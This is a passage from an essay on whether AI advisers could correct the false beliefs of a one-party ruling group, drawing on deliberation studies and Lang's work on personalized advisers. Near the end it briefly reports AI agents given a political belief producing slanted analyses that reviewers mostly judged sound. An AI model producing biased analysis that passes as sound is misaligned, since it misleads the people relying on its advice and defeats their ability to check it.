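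If only one party remains, its members may no longer need certain beliefs to set themselves apart from rivals, so they could find it easier to reconsider those beliefs. But the group would also lose opponents who had good reason to look for its mistakes.

Loyalty within the ruling group would still matter, and could matter more. Members of a movement sometimes compete to prove their commitment by adopting more extreme positions, in what is called a purity spiral. This happened in the French Revolution's Reign of Terror and in Mao's Cultural Revolution. A movement can also find new enemies among people who share its ideology or religion. Stalin executed communists who followed Trotsky, and ISIS killed other Muslims for not being pious enough. Under such conditions, an official who privately accepts an AI adviser's evidence may be afraid to repeat it.

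### Like-minded people talking to each other

Most of the experiments tested people one at a time, but a ruling group will also discuss what its advisers tell it. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie studied 63 Colorado citizens who discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. After talking among themselves, liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives became more conservative. Members of each group also ended up agreeing more with one another, according to the team's 2006 working paper.

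The sample was small, and every group was like-minded, so the results do not show how the same people would have responded to opponents. But a ruling group that has excluded its opponents would resemble the groups in this experiment.

Discussion can make people more certain without anyone being biased. Suppose six officials are undecided about a claim, at odds of 1 to 1. Each then learns one argument that should multiply those odds by 1.5, which makes each of them 60% sure. If the six arguments are different and independent, sharing them should multiply the original odds by 1.5 six times. That gives odds of about 11.4 to 1, so everyone should end up about 92% sure.

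But if all six officials got the same argument from the same AI adviser, they have only one argument between them and should stay at 60%. Officials who don't realize this will mistake repetition of the adviser's opinion for independent agreement among colleagues. A ruling group's consensus is therefore weaker evidence the more the group relies on a single adviser.

Discussion among like-minded people does not always make them more extreme. In *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) randomly assigned people with permissive or restrictive views on immigration to like-minded or mixed groups. People with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even in like-minded groups. Grönlund and colleagues attribute this to the norms and procedures of deliberation. That is plausible, but they randomly assigned group membership and did not vary the rules of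 discussion, so the explanation depends on a comparison with earlier studies.

*Depolarizing Through Deliberation in Civics Education* also reports that facilitated discussion moderated the views of like-minded high-school students, most of whom called themselves liberal. An AI adviser could facilitate a ruling group's discussions and make sure that members heard objections. But unlike the students, who did not choose their procedure, a ruling group could switch off a facilitator it disliked.

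One experiment suggests that the benefits may also be short-lived. In *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organization. Discussion made their choices fairer in both like-minded and mixed groups, but this effect vanished when they went back to deciding alone. The benefit might therefore last in a committee that keeps deliberating and makes every decision together, but it might be lost if a single leader listens to the discussion and then decides alone.

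### Advisers that work from their user's own values

Whether an adviser provides an independent check depends on what its developers build it to do. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) considers personalized AI advisers, which help people live by their own values instead of promoting a fixed creed such as utilitarianism or Calvinism. Such an adviser would model both the user as she is and the person she aspires to be, and its advice would aim to narrow the gap.

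A problem arises when the user rejects the advice. In one of Lang's examples, a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat a meat dish her host has offered. The adviser appeals to her vegetarian ideals, and she replies that she does not hold them. The adviser may have misunderstood her, she may have changed her mind, or she may be making excuses.

The Anchoring Problem is Lang's term for the difficulty of deciding which version of the user to follow. An adviser that "drops anchor" sticks to the values the user started with and may miss a real change of heart, while one that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she now says about her values, including her excuses.

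The problem is more serious for an ideologue. Suppose a party official who aspires to be a better revolutionary begins to doubt whether the party should imprison its critics. Helping him become the person he aspires to be would mean helping him overcome his doubt. An adviser that held him to his original aspiration could treat his conscience as a weakness, much as it would treat the vegetarian's appetite. An adviser that followed his aspirations as they changed would let him change his mind, but it would also go along with a leader who had promised to free political prisoners and now claimed that national security required keeping them in prison.

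Lang recognizes that a lapse from someone's stated values can be an improvement. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes it is wrong. An adviser that only defended Huck's considered opinion would have told him to turn Jim in.

As a remedy, Lang proposes co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons. The adviser points out where the user's stated values, aspirations and behaviour conflict. It demands more explanation for a sudden, large change of values than for a minor, clearly motivated one. It can refuse to revise its understanding of the user until he has given his reasons for the change, but it doesn't overrule him.

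An adviser that by default supports the outlook its user endorses on reflection would be better than one that flatters him. But the user would have to do more to justify a claim that his values have changed than to justify the values themselves. Someone who has believed in a doctrine for thirty years might therefore have little to explain until he started to doubt it.

Lang considers the objection that such an adviser could strengthen the convictions of an aspiring eugenicist who favours forced sterilization. One reply is that developers could exclude values far outside accepted moral debate, but that would not restrain a ruling group that could decide what counts as accepted. Lang's preferred reply is that co-reasoning would subject the eugenicist to scrutiny, which should leave him better off if people tend to abandon bad values when they examine them. Whether they do is the point in dispute.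 Lang also assumes that people choose their advisers freely in a market, so the proposal was not meant for a state that imposes one on its officials.

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objected that other people could use personalized advisers to manipulate their users. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replied that a properly designed adviser would take in information only from its user once the two were paired. This might keep out manipulators, but it could also keep out the independent evidence that a ruler needs. If frightened subordinates tell him that the harvest was good, he will pass this on to the adviser, which will have no separate reports to check it against.

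Queloz also worried that a user would struggle to argue with an adviser that could cite 132 earlier occasions when they had felt differently. Lang answered that people ought to find strong evidence hard to resist. A ruler is more likely to resist it too easily, because he can replace an adviser that keeps winning the argument.

AI does not rule out an independent check. The group could compare advisers from several developers, including foreign ones, and give them access to records that its own officials had not selected. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that society may need to do a lot of work to be able to verify and test claims that AI advice is honest. Rulers would need that ability too. AI agents given a political belief have produced slanted analyses that reviewers mostly judged sound, so even a leader who wanted the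 truth could have trouble recognizing a biased adviser.

Anyone who assumes that the advisers add no independent check is therefore predicting what the group will choose. A group that wants vindication can easily choose advisers that agree with it, but one that mostly wants to govern well has good reason to choose independent ones, even though they would sometimes embarrass its leaders.

### What could still force a correction

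A ruling group might face pressure from its own citizens. Nonviolent protest has ended many regimes, but not the most totalitarian ones. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies brought down Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge. AI could make resistance even harder by automating surveillance and censorship.

Foreign competition is a more promising way to correct a ruling group's errors. A state that makes its AI systems agree with its doctrine may fall behind one that lets them follow the evidence. But competition discourages only the errors that weaken a state. A government with a false theory of economics may lose a war because it cannot build enough tanks, but it may be at no disadvantage if it is wrong about who deserves to suffer. If a single group controlled the whole world, even the pressure to get economics right would be weaker.

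Competition might also produce advisers that separate practical facts from doctrine, as past regimes did. An adviser's answers could match its users' beliefs about history and religion but rely on evidence for anything that affected their power. The regime would then avoid most of the harm from its false beliefs and have less reason to give them up.

Many regimes have changed course when their leaders died. The Chinese Communist Party moved from Mao's revolutionary programme to more pragmatic government under his successors, without Mao having to change his mind. Advanced AI might eventually make it possible to extend leaders' lives indefinitely or copy their minds into computers. A ruling group could then keep the same leaders, with the same convictions, for as long as it stayed in power.
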